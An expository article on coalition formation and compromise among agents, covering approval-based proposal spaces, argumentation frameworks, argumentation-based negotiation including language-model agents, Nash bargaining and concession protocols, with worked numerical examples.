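# Coalition formation and compromise between agents' proposals

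## What does it mean for agents to compromise on a proposal?

When a group wants to replace a rule, a budget or a law, each member may want a different replacement. The theory of coalition formation around compromise proposals studies how the group can arrive at a proposal that many members prefer to the status quo, even if it is nobody's first choice. The theory belongs partly to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and partly to research on multi-agent systems, where the agents may be people, parties or computer programs.

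A housing cooperative of three households has no rule on shared work. Ana drafts a rule under which every household owes nine hours a month in the garden. Ben wants nine hours of repairs instead, and Chloe nine hours of childcare. Each of them prefers having no rule to either of the other two drafts, so each draft gets one vote out of three and nothing changes. Then somebody suggests three hours of each kind of work. The total is still nine hours, and although this is nobody's favourite, all three households prefer it to having no rule.

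Most of the vocabulary here comes from *United for Change* (2021) by Elkind, Grossi and colleagues. An *agent* is a participant with preferences over proposals. A *proposal* is a possible joint decision, represented as a point in a space of alternatives. In the cooperative, a point has three coordinates: the monthly hours of gardening, repairs and childcare. Each agent has an *ideal point*, the point she likes best, which is (9, 0, 0) for Ana, (0, 9, 0) for Ben and (0, 0, 9) for Chloe. The *status quo*, written r, is the alternative that stays in force if no proposal wins, here (0, 0, 0). An agent *approves* a proposal if it is strictly closer to her ideal point than the status quo is.

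Ana's ideal point is 9 away from the status quo and about 12.7 away from Ben's draft, so she does not approve his draft. The mixed proposal (3, 3, 3) is about 7.3 away from her ideal point and, by symmetry, from Ben's and Chloe's, so all three approve it. Nobody approves (6, 6, 6), because agents approve only proposals that are strictly closer than the status quo, and this one is exactly as far away, at 9 from each ideal point.

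Whether a proposal counts as a compromise depends on how the distance between proposals is measured, and in applications somebody has to choose that measure. Straight-line distance in hours assumes that Ana minds an unwanted hour of childcare exactly as much as a missing hour in the garden. If she minds childcare three times as much, stretching that axis to match moves (3, 3, 3) out to 11.2 from her ideal point, and she votes against it.

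### Approval as a circle

When a proposal consists of two numbers, we can draw it as a point in the plane. An agent approves exactly the proposals inside the circle that is centered on its ideal point and passes through the status quo, r. The circle is large when the ideal point is far from r, so an agent who is unhappy with the status quo will accept many alternatives. An agent whose ideal point is r has a circle of radius zero and approves nothing. If a proposal is a single number, the circle becomes an interval (with r at 0 and an ideal point of 10, everything strictly between 0 and 20). With three numbers, it becomes a sphere.

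Every agent's circle passes through r. If two agents both want some change, their circles overlap unless their ideal points lie in exactly opposite directions from r, in which case the circles touch only at r. So the two agents can nearly always find a proposal they both approve, provided every point on the sheet can be proposed.

For larger groups, a proposal that every agent approves exists exactly when all the ideal points lie strictly on one side of some straight line through r. An agent approves a proposal p when its ideal point is closer to p than to r. These ideal points are the ones on p's side of the perpendicular bisector of the segment from r to p. If all the ideal points lie strictly on one side of a line through r, we can choose p by moving a short distance from r into that side, at right angles to the line. The bisector is then parallel to the line, and if the distance is short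 enough, every ideal point lies beyond the bisector, so everyone approves p. Conversely, if everyone approves some p, all the ideal points lie strictly on one side of the line through r parallel to the bisector.

"Short enough" means less than twice the distance from the line to the nearest ideal point. If one member of a group wants very little change, the group may therefore agree unanimously only on a proposal that barely differs from the status quo. The proposal's *support*, the number of agents who approve it, is then as high as possible, although hardly anyone has gained much.

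Other kinds of proposal call for other distances. For a text made of yes-or-no clauses, the distance between two drafts can be the number of clauses on which they differ. Suppose none of three possible clauses is in force, and an agent wants the first two but not the third. She approves either of the first two alone, both together, or all three. She does not approve the first together with the third, because that draft differs from her ideal on two clauses, just as the current text does.

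### Coalitions in a three-agent example

Suppose there are three agents and four proposals, a, b, c and d. The first agent approves {a, b}, the second {b, c} and the third {b, c, d}. Counting approvals gives a support of 1 for a, 3 for b, 2 for c and 1 for d.

The count depends only on the approval sets, but coordinates make the example easier to picture. With r at (0, 0), a at (−2, 1), b at (0, 1), c at (2, 1) and d at (5, 1), the ideal points below produce these approval sets.

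| Agent | Ideal point | Distance to r | to a | to b | to c | to d | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, 2) | 2.83 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 4.12 | 7.07 | a, b |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.12 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 3.16 | b, c |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 3.61 | 5.10 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 2.24 | b, c, d |

With these positions b is the proposal each agent likes least among those she approves, and it is also the only one that all three approve. (The example needs at least two dimensions. On a single line, agents who all approve b would sit on the same side of r, and the one further out would approve everything the nearer one does. Agents 1 and 2 each approve something the other rejects.)

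A *coalition* is a set of agents together with one proposal that all of them approve. Agents 2 and 3 can form a coalition with proposal c, but agents 1 and 2 cannot, because agent 1 prefers the status quo to c. A *coalition structure* divides all the agents into coalitions so that every agent belongs to exactly one. In one such structure, agent 1 is alone with a, and agents 2 and 3 are together with c. In another, all three agents form a single coalition around b. Separate coalitions can hold the same proposal, so agents 1, 2 and 3 could also each be alone with b.

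The first two structures are both legitimate. In the first, every agent supports her favourite proposal, and c already has a majority. In the second, agents 2 and 3 have given up some of what they wanted so that agent 1 could join. Whether they would do so depends on what agents care about and on which moves between structures the process permits. In the model of Elkind and colleagues, roughly, agents will move to a larger coalition as long as they approve its proposal. It is reasonable to doubt that two agents who already hold a majority would do this. The assumption is easier to defend where change needs more than a bare majority, or where the group values broad consent for its own sake.

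### Choosing an option and finding one

If the three agents had voted on only a, c and d, the highest support they could have reached would have been 2. A better voting rule would not have helped, because b would not have been on the ballot. Most of voting theory takes a list of options as given and studies how to combine people's preferences over it. In the cooperative, and in much of political life, coming up with an option worth voting on happens earlier and is harder.

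The group can't put every possible proposal on the ballot, because there are too many for anyone to rank. Even the cooperative has 1,000 possible rules if each kind of work can take any whole number of hours from zero to nine, and a text with 50 yes-or-no clauses has about a million billion versions. Elkind and colleagues therefore describe a deliberation process in which agents search the space of proposals by forming coalitions. They offer it as a foundation for analysing online systems such as LiquidFeedback, where members of an organisation develop and vote on proposals, and Polis, where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's.

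Deliberation and voting still depend on each other. Cozic and Roy (2024), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, describe work on how deliberative and aggregative approaches interact, where aggregation means combining individual attitudes into a collective one. Approval is a small aggregative element inside the deliberative model, since each agent in effect votes between p and r.

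The comparison with r also means that a compromise can be overturned after it is adopted. Suppose the cooperative adopts (3, 3, 3), which becomes the new status quo. Ana and Ben can now propose four and a half hours each of gardening and repairs, with no childcare. This proposal is about 6.4 from each of their ideal points, while (3, 3, 3) is about 7.3 away, so both approve it and outvote Chloe. Even a proposal that many agents approve may not withstand such a challenge, which is one reason researchers have studied further conditions. These include Pareto efficiency (no other proposal is better for someone and worse for no one) and the proportional veto core (no group can block the proposal with the blocking power its size gives it).

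*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman and Shapiro, 2025) describes finding compromises as fundamental to three older lines of research: argumentation, negotiation and mediation. In argumentation, agents exchange reasons and objections, and what they can jointly accept depends on which arguments withstand the objections. In negotiation, they exchange offers and make concessions. In mediation, a third party, the *mediator*, suggests proposals but cannot impose them. The model of Elkind and colleagues adds a common geometric setting in which one can prove when coalition-building ends well. It appeared as the preprint *United for Change* in January 2020, at the AI conference AAAI in 2021, and in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare* as *United for change* in 2024. In practice, agents can gather around a proposal only after somebody has thought of it, and Briman and Shapiro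 still consider how to find such proposals effectively an open question. Their test case is the joint drafting of a constitution, where the points in the space are texts.

### Easy and hard problems

To describe how hard it is to find a good compromise, we need a few notions from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

Suppose 100 agents are drafting a text with 50 yes-or-no clauses, and someone claims that 80 of the agents approve of a certain draft. A computer can check this claim in an instant, since it takes only about ten thousand small comparisons. Finding such a draft by trying every version takes much longer, about 13 days at a billion drafts per second. With 100 clauses, checking a single draft takes only twice as long, but the search takes some 40 trillion years.

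An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. If the steps grow with the square, doubling the input quadruples the work. In the search through all drafts, adding just one clause doubles the work. Computer scientists treat polynomial time as the rough boundary of what is feasible. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that polynomial-time algorithms can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not any algorithm can find one that fast. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with a Sudoku puzzle, which may take a long time to solve although a completed grid takes seconds to check.

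Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than checking every group of 300. This problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for any one of the tens of thousands of NP-complete problems would therefore give a fast method for all of them. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP can be translated into it this way, whether or not the problem itself is in NP.

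"P versus NP" is the open question of whether such a fast method exists, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the answer is no, and Fortnow believes this too. A proof that a problem is NP-complete is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm solves all its cases. Computational Complexity points out that even if P and NP differ, existing software could still handle the cases people care about. A cooperative with three households, for example, is too small to be a hard case.

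OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, in October 2026. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm has a running time that grows somewhat more slowly than that, though still far faster than any polynomial. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm offers nothing new for many other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT produces too many variables. Proofs of NP-completeness are unaffected. Results that relied on the hypothesis to show that a problem needs a particular amount of time have lost their support, though some may still be true.

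## How can agents use arguments to choose coalitions?

The usual formal model of argument comes from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung wanted to capture the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His model consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which, and it ignores the arguments' content.

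In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about whose government is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with one that does not recognise it. The second replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the other government is terrorist, which would justify not recognising it. This third argument attacks the reply and nobody answers it, so both of the first speaker's arguments are accepted.

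A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member. It *defends* an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is *admissible*. Dung gives several rules, called *semantics*, for picking the sets a reasonable person could accept. A *preferred* set is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. A *stable* set is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. The cautious rule builds the *grounded* set by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding whatever they defend, and repeating until there is nothing new to add. In the quarrel, the first round yields the remark about terrorism and the second adds the argument it defends.

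The rules can give different results. Nixon was a Quaker, so presumably a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, so presumably not one. These two arguments attack each other. Each forms a preferred and stable set by itself, while the grounded set is empty. Every framework has at least one preferred set, which may be empty, but some frameworks have no stable set.

Dung also proved that his stable sets match the solutions von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed for games with many players. Those games are largely about who sides with whom, so his result is closely related to coalition formation.

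### Coalitions in place of arguments

*Towards a Formal Model for Task Allocation via Coalition Formation* (Amgoud, 2005) adapts Dung's argumentation framework by replacing arguments with possible coalitions. The model takes three inputs: the possible coalitions, a relation specifying which of them conflict, and a preference ranking over them. One coalition defeats another if the two conflict and the other is not preferred to it. (Amgoud calls this "attack" and uses "defeat" for conflict alone; later papers mostly swap the terms.) Her *basic* semantics is Dung's cautious construction, and her stable and preferred semantics are also his.

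In her main application, a coalition is a group of agents with a task. Together the members must have the abilities the task requires, and every member must be needed. Two coalitions conflict if they share an agent or have the same task. Each coalition has a numerical value, and these values determine the preferences.

Suppose four households could form three working groups: a = {1, 2} to mend the roof, b = {2, 3} to dig a drain, and c = {3, 4} to paint the stairwell. Groups a and b both need household 2, and b and c both need household 3. Groups a and c share no household and have different tasks, so they are compatible.

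Without preferences, any two conflicting coalitions defeat each other. Each of the three coalitions is defeated by at least one other, so the cautious construction has nothing to start from and selects no coalitions. The set {a, c} is admissible because only b defeats either member, and both members defeat b. The set {b} is also admissible because b defeats both a and c. Neither set can be enlarged and remain admissible, so the households have two rival outcomes.

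If a is preferred to b, then b no longer defeats a, and the first round of the cautious construction selects a. The second round adds c, because a defeats b, the only threat to c. The outcome is {a, c} under all three semantics. Taken literally, one of Amgoud's definitions would still make {b} stable, because it only requires a stable set to conflict with everything outside it. That would contradict her result that every stable set is also preferred, so the definition must require defeat, which takes preferences into account.

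| Preferences | Basic semantics | Preferred and stable semantics |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | {a, c} or {b} |
| a over b | {a, c} | {a, c} |
| b over a | nothing | {a, c} or {b} |
| b over a and over c | {b} | {b} |

Preferring b to a settles nothing, because c still defeats b and thereby protects a.

The last row shows a weakness of the method. If b is worth 5 and a and c are worth 4 each, the method selects b, although a and c together would be worth 8 and would include all four households. The preferences compare individual coalitions, not sets of coalitions. If all the values differ, the procedure amounts to repeatedly choosing the most valuable remaining coalition and removing those that conflict with it. This is quick and easy to explain, but the result can be far worse than the best division. It can also leave some agents without a coalition, as {b} does with households 1 and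 4, whereas a coalition structure as defined by Elkind and colleagues includes every agent.

Amgoud proves that agents who report their abilities truthfully and assign the same values to the coalitions will each compute the same coalition structure independently, so they don't need to negotiate. Requiring equal values is demanding, though, and Ana, Ben and Chloe from the cooperative would not meet that condition.

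### How much computation the choice takes

The basic semantics is easy to compute. Each round adds at least one coalition or ends the construction, so n possible coalitions need at most about n rounds, and each round only requires checking which coalitions defeat which others. A companion paper by Amgoud, *An Argumentation-Based Model for Reasoning About Coalition Structures*, adds a procedure that tests a single coalition without computing the whole structure.

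The bolder semantics, preferred and stable, take more computation. *Modelling Coalitions* (Bulling, Dix and Chesñevar, 2008) notes, citing earlier work, that deciding whether a given argument belongs to at least one preferred set is NP-complete, as is deciding whether it belongs to at least one stable set. Both problems remain NP-complete for coalitions with values, because these can encode a logical formula. Each variable in the formula is represented by two high-value coalitions, "true" and "false", that share an agent, so at most one of them can be chosen. Each condition the formula imposes is represented by a medium-value coalition that shares an agent with every "true" or "false" coalition that would satisfy the condition. Finally, one low-value coalition shares an agent with each of the medium-value ones. To defend it, a set must defeat all the medium-value coalitions, which requires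 a consistent choice of "true" and "false" that satisfies every condition.

Checking a proposed answer is easier, at least for stable sets, because one can check each coalition outside the set to see whether some member defeats it. Checking a preferred set generally requires ruling out every larger admissible set, which is itself a hard problem. This difficulty disappears in Amgoud's task application because conflicts there are mutual and preferences contain no cycles. Under those two conditions, the preferred sets and the stable sets are the same.

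All of these costs are relative to the number of possible coalitions, and 30 agents can already form about a billion different groups.

### Power to act and willingness to join

Amgoud's preferences leave out what a coalition could do once it exists. Bulling and colleagues add this by combining her model with alternating-time temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "agents 1 and 2 have a joint strategy that guarantees x, whatever the others do". They extend the language to also express that a group can build a coalition that is acceptable under the chosen argumentation semantics and can guarantee x.

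In their example, three agents want three different outcomes, x, y and z. Agents 1 and 2 can force x by acting together. But x is what agent 1 wants, and agent 2 can secure y alone. Agents 2 and 3 can even secure y and z at once. In the argumentation part of the model, agent 1 is in conflict with both of the others. Agent 2 also attacks agent 3, but agent 3 ranks higher, so that attack does not count. The preferred sets are {1} and {2, 3}. Agents 1 and 2 thus have the power to bring about x and will never form the coalition that could use it. (The paper lists the same two sets as grounded. By Dung's definition there is only one grounded set, and here it is empty.)

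The treatment of agent 2's attack is questionable. A ranking can sensibly decide which of two coalitions gives way when they compete for a worker, but when two agents are supposed to become allies, ranking one below the other leaves its objection unanswered.

The added expressiveness makes statements harder to check. Checking a statement of the original logic takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the statement. With the new statements, the problem is in Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could also call a solver for NP problems. Bulling and Dix (2010), in *Modelling and Verifying Coalitions using Argumentation and ATL*, prove that in the most natural cases the problem is as hard as any in that class. They also add goals as a reason to join, and let the possible alliances depend on who starts recruiting. For example, two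 agents may lack the money to win over a third and a fourth, while three agents together have enough.

These models still require that the members of a coalition not defeat one another, but political parties often break this rule. *Coalition Formability Semantics with Conflict-Eliminable Sets of Arguments* (Arisaka and Satoh, 2017) gives the example of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, whose factions argue over the details of policy but belong to one party. If allies had to be free of conflict, the party would not count as a coalition.

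Arisaka and Satoh give each argument a capacity, a whole number for how much content it has, and each attack a strength. A set of arguments is acceptable as a party if no internal attack is stronger than the capacity of the argument it hits. Suppose a party's tax plan has capacity 5 and a faction attacks it with strength 2. The party is still acceptable, but the plan's capacity drops to 3. The party can use only those 3 against other parties, since it would lose credibility by arguing for points its own members dispute, but rivals can attack all 5.

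On this account, a party profits from a merger if the larger alliance is no worse defended and deals with at least as many of the party's attackers. One side may profit when the other does not. A party may also gain from a large alliance but not from a smaller one on the way to it, so a party that adds allies one at a time may stop before reaching the large one. Arisaka and Satoh offer four standards for when a coalition can form, depending on whether one side or both must profit and on whether the future alliances that the merger rules out also count. The numbers are inputs, however, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure what share of a tax plan a faction's objection destroys.

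### Reasons that come with an offer

In argumentation-based negotiation, agents introduce arguments during the conversation, whereas the approaches described so far fix the arguments, or the coalitions that take their place, from the start. In *A framework for argumentation-based negotiation* (Sierra, Jennings and colleagues, 1997), agents send proposals together with reasons for accepting them, and a reason can change the recipient's mental state.

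Amgoud and Vesic (2012), in *A formal analysis of the role of argumentation in negotiation dialogues*, illustrate this with two professors hiring a research assistant. The first ranks Carla above John and John above Mary. The second ranks John above Carla and Carla above Mary, because John works on his topic. If they can only exchange names, either one gives in, they settle on Mary, or they hire nobody. But the first professor mentions that Carla has the better publication record and has recently done interesting work on the second professor's own topic. The second did not know this, and it leads him to prefer Carla too.

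*A Unified and General Framework for Argumentation-based Negotiation* (Amgoud, Dimopoulos and Moraitis, 2007) describes the mechanism for two agents. Each agent has its own arguments, its own ranking of them, and a list of which arguments support which offers. Offers supported by an accepted argument are acceptable to the agent and rank highest, followed by offers whose arguments are undecided, offers with no arguments, and finally offers whose arguments have all been rejected. An agent that receives a new argument adds it to its collection and re-evaluates every offer.

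In one example from Amgoud and colleagues, two agents, say a buyer and a seller, face two offers. The seller favours the first offer, and his argument for it outranks the argument for the second. The buyer knows a third argument that undermines the seller's. When she states it, it defeats his argument and restores the argument for the second offer, which he then proposes himself. In another example, both agents know the same two arguments but rank them in opposite ways. Neither has a new argument to offer the other, and the negotiation fails. Amgoud and colleagues prove that every dialogue under their rules ends, and that it ends in an offer acceptable to both agents if such an offer exists at any step.

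Amgoud and Vesic go further and conclude that arguing can improve an outcome but never worsen it. That conclusion depends heavily on how they judge outcomes. Their benchmark is what an agent would choose if it knew all the arguments on both sides, and they count a failed negotiation as better than a deal that one side accepted in ignorance. They prove that some exchange of arguments reaches an ideal solution where one exists, such as one in which both sides disclose everything. But a selective exchange can do harm even by their own benchmark. They mention a house with two bathrooms and high energy consumption. A seller who brings up only the bathrooms may persuade a buyer to take a house she would have turned down with full information.

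In *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, Rosenfeld and Kraus analysed more than 130 human discussions and 140 questionnaires and found that argumentation theory predicts people's choice of arguments poorly. In the journal version, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2016) compared several programs that suggest arguments to people in a discussion. People used the suggestions significantly more often when the program combined a prediction of human behaviour with rules of thumb than when it relied on argumentation theory. Dung's semantics may still be a good standard for what people ought to accept, but a mediator who expects people to follow it will often be wrong.

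Language models have made arguments much easier to produce. In *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiate the requirements for a piece of software, each speaking for one concern. For a self-driving car, the safety agent asks for 500 milliseconds to cross-check the sensors. The efficiency agent objects that the planning cycle allows only 30. The safety agent then proposes a fast check within 30 milliseconds and a thorough one within 500. The system records this refinement as an attack on both the original proposal and the objection, and accepts it under Dung's semantics. Merging the two demands might have produced a figure like 100 milliseconds, with no record of whose concern had prevailed.

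Independent evaluators rated the system's justifications at 4.32 on average, against 3.07 for a version that merged demands by rules of thumb. In the main experiments, the cautious and preferred semantics always gave the same result, because all attacks came from fixed rules under which a refinement automatically beats the objection it responds to. Whether the refinement really met the objection depended on the language models. When Cheng and colleagues also admitted less certain conflicts between separate negotiations, attacks began to form cycles and the two semantics gave different results.

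In *MIND* (2026), where language-model agents plan a trip together, the effect of a stated reason is hard to separate from that of mere insistence. One agent wants accommodation with a review score of 4.0, and another thinks 3.5 would do. The first repeats its proposal, adding that 4.0 ensures comfort, and the second gives in. *MIND* attributes this change to the proposer's persistence. In Dung's model, repeating a proposal adds no argument and should change nothing. In another *MIND* scenario, about restaurant prices, a more strongly committed voter holds out through all three rounds and the negotiation fails.

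### Arguments and fixed ideal points

In the model of Elkind and colleagues, Ana's ideal point is fixed, so a proposal can win her vote only if it is close enough to that point. She rejects Ben's draft, nine hours of repairs, because it is further from her ideal point than the status quo is. Suppose Ben then tells her that the insurer will cancel the building's policy unless somebody fixes the wiring. If her ideal point moves from nine hours of gardening to four of gardening and five of repairs, Ben's draft is about 5.7 away from it and the status quo about 6.4, so she approves the unchanged draft. Searching through the space of proposals could not have won her approval for this draft while her ideal point stayed fixed.

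Modelling arguments requires more inputs than using fixed ideal points, where the modeller needs only three numbers for each household in the cooperative. For a debate with 20 arguments, somebody has to judge whether one argument attacks another in each of 380 ordered pairs, decide which argument supports which proposal, and find out how each household ranks the arguments. The negotiation models of Amgoud and her co-authors also assume that both sides recognise each other's arguments and agree on which ones conflict. To choose its arguments well, an agent also needs to know something about the other side's views. *Argumentation-based Negotiation with Incomplete Opponent Profiles* (Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis, 2019) gives a method for agents that know only some of those views to look for arguments that are likely to work anyway.

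In both negotiation models, a new argument can change how an agent ranks the offers, but not how it ranks the arguments. If Ana has heard about the wiring and still cares more about the garden, Ben has to offer her something.

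## How do negotiating agents and mediators reach a compromise?

Bargaining theory addresses how much Ben should offer Ana. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) studied how much two people should each expect to gain when they can cooperate in several ways but need each other's consent for any of them.

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number that reflects how much a person wants it. Nash sets both people's utility to zero when they fail to cooperate, which corresponds to the status quo r. The units are arbitrary, so multiplying all of Ana's numbers by ten makes no difference. The two may also agree on a lottery between deals, whose utility is the average of the deals' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

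Nash places three conditions on a fair bargain. No other available deal can be better for both people. If the situation is symmetric, so that, for example, gains of 7 and 3 are possible whenever gains of 3 and 7 are, both people must gain the same amount. If some of the other deals become unavailable, the fair bargain must stay the same. Nash proves that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains.

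The proof starts by choosing units so that each person gains exactly 1 from the deal with the largest product of gains. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery that gave a small chance of that deal and otherwise the original one would have a product above 1. The proof then adds imaginary deals until the possible gains fill a large symmetric square with one side on the line where gains add up to 2. Within the square, (1, 1) is the only point that gives both people the same gain and that no other point improves on for both, so it is the fair bargain there. It remains the fair bargain when the imaginary deals are removed.

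In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which add up to 18 instead of 17 but have a product of only 56. The two therefore give up a little total gain for a more even split. If the numbers were dollars and the two could pay each other, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack 5, and each would make a profit of 9. Nash shows that bargainers who can use money to pay each other like this always make equal profits.

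The condition about unavailable deals is the most open to doubt. Suppose an even split is the fair bargain when Ana and Ben divide ten units, and a new regulation then caps Ana's share at five. An even split is still possible, so by Nash's condition it is still the fair bargain. Yet Ana now gets the most she could under any deal, while Ben gets half of his maximum.

In the cooperative, a household's utility can be defined as how much closer a proposal is to the household's ideal point than the status quo is. If only Ana and Ben are bargaining, the product rule gives four and a half hours of gardening and four and a half hours of repairs, which is the same draft they could use to outvote Chloe.

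### Who concedes, and how far

Nash's rule identifies a deal but does not describe how two people would reach it. In everyday bargaining, both sides start with demands that suit them and then make concessions. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) set out formal rules for this process, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin called the *monotonic concession protocol* in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994).

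*Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes the monotonic concession protocol for two agents, in which both make an offer at the same time in every round. After the first round, each agent either repeats its last offer or makes one that the other agent likes better. They reach a deal as soon as one agent's offer is worth at least as much to the other as the other's own offer. If both agents repeat their offers in the same round, the negotiation fails and both get zero utility. If the number of possible deals is finite, the negotiation must end, because agents can't take back concessions.

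The protocol leaves open who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed in 1930 that it should be the side less willing to risk a breakdown. Suppose A would get a from her own offer and b from B's. Her willingness to risk conflict is

Z = (a − b) / a,

which is what she loses by accepting B's offer, divided by what she loses if the talks fail. If she stands firm and B stands firm with probability p, she gets a with probability 1 − p and otherwise nothing. This is at least as good as accepting b only if (1 − p) × a is at least b, that is, if p is at most Z. Her risk value is therefore the highest probability of a breakdown at which standing firm still makes sense for her.

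Suppose A and B are splitting ten units, and each agent's utility is the number of units it gets. A offers (8, 2), eight for itself and two for B, while B offers (3, 7). A's risk value is (8 − 3)/8 = 5/8, or about 0.63, and B's is (7 − 2)/7 = 5/7, or about 0.71. A concedes because its risk value is lower. In the version in Endriss's lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006), A concedes just enough to make B's risk value lower than its own. In whole units, that means offering (6, 4), since (7, 3) would only make the two values equal.

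| A's offer | B's offer | A's risk value | B's risk value | Products | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | (3, 7) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 16 and 21 | A concedes |
| (6, 4) | (3, 7) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 24 and 21 | B concedes |
| (6, 4) | (5, 5) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 24 and 25 | A concedes |
| (5, 5) | (5, 5) | | | 25 and 25 | agreement |

In each row, and in general, the side whose offer has the smaller product concedes. A's risk value equals 1 − b/a, so in the first row it is 1 − 3/8, and B's is 1 − 2/7. A's is lower exactly when 3/8 is greater than 2/7. Multiplying both sides by 8 × 7 gives 3 × 7 > 8 × 2, which means that A's offer has the smaller product. The side that concedes replaces its offer with one that has a larger product, and this continues until no larger product exists. John Harsanyi proved in 1956 that two agents who follow Zeuthen's strategy reach the deal that Nash's rule selects.

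Zeuthen's strategy can be exploited in the last step. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two postmen who each have one letter for the same address. One of them should take both letters, and they only have to settle which one. If both follow the strategy, they concede at the same moment and toss a coin. But a postman who expects the other to concede can repeat his demand, and the other then carries both letters for certain. If both try this, the talks fail and both make the trip. Zlotkin and Rosenschein repair the strategy by having agents choose at random in the last step, with probabilities set so that neither gains by deviating. As a result, some negotiations fail even though a deal was available.

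A simpler procedure avoids the problem. Each agent names one deal, and the deal with the larger product wins. Each agent does best to name its favourite among the deals with the largest product. Making concessions at least resembles what negotiators already do, but here the agents would first have to accept the product rule, and Endriss asks why anyone would agree to such a procedure.

Both procedures also require the agents to know each other's utilities, which gives them a reason to lie. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, two honest postmen toss a coin to decide who delivers everything, and each saves 4 units of walking on average. If one of them hides a letter that he can deliver on a short walk, the other has to agree to take all the remaining letters, and the liar saves 6. If the postmen can also bargain over the odds of the coin toss, the same lie reduces the liar's average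 saving to 3.75, which is less than he would save by being honest.

Few people choose a complete strategy before they negotiate, let alone stick to it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) argue that theories that assume such a strategy fit computer programs better, since a program normally follows a strategy its designer chose beforehand.

### More than two parties

Groups cannot always break a compromise down into deals between pairs. Endriss imagines three agents in a circle, each holding one item. Each agent likes its left neighbour's item best, its own second best and its right neighbour's least. No two of them will swap, because one would end up with its least favourite item. If all three pass their items to the right at the same time, each gets its favourite.

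The definition of agreement extends easily to groups of more than two agents: they reach agreement on an offer if every agent likes it at least as much as its own current offer. Concessions are harder to define, because an offer that is better for one opponent may be worse for another. Endriss compares seven definitions of a concession.

| Type of concession | Condition on the new offer | Must the process end? | Can some agent always concede until there is agreement? |
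|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | better for every other agent | yes | no |
| Weak | better for at least one other agent | no | yes |
| Pareto | better for at least one other agent, worse for none | yes | no |
| Utilitarian | raises the sum of the others' utilities | yes | yes |
| Egalitarian | raises the lowest utility among the others | yes | no |
| Nash | raises the product of the others' utilities | yes | only if every deal gives everyone more than zero |
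| Egocentric | worse for the agent who makes it | yes | yes |

With weak concessions, an agent can alternate forever between an offer that pleases one opponent and an offer that pleases another. For Pareto concessions, Endriss's original example of a deadlock was wrong, and Endriss's *Errata* lists the question as open. Four agents are enough to settle it. Suppose the only possible deals are a, b, c and d, and the agents rank them as follows, from best to worst:

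- Agent 1: a, b, c, d
- Agent 2: b, a, d, c
- Agent 3: c, d, a, b
- Agent 4: d, c, b, a

Each of the four agents starts by offering its favourite. If any agent switches to another proposal, at least one of the other three is worse off. For example, if agent 1 moves from a to b, agent 3 is worse off. No agent can therefore make a Pareto concession, even though they have not reached an agreement.

Utilitarian concessions avoid both problems, but they are hard to verify. When there are two agents, each can tell from its own utilities whether the other has conceded, but when there are more, no single agent can tell whether the sum of several agents' utilities has gone up. Only strong concessions let the other agents detect every violation without exchanging information.

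Zeuthen's strategy is also hard to extend to more than two agents. One extension calculates an agent's risk value using whichever of the other offers is worst for that agent. In an example from Endriss, agent 1's offer gives the three agents utilities of 10, 9 and 9. The other two offers give them 8, 10 and 5, and 8, 5 and 10. Agent 1 has the lowest risk value, 0.2 against 0.5 for the others, so it has to concede. But no offer it can make changes the risk values usefully, and the negotiation gets stuck. Agent 1's current offer looks like the obvious compromise, since its utilities multiply to 810, against 400 for each of the other offers. Here the agents would do better with the simpler procedure in which everyone names a deal and the one with the largest product wins, which works for any number of agents.

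### Asking for less to agree sooner

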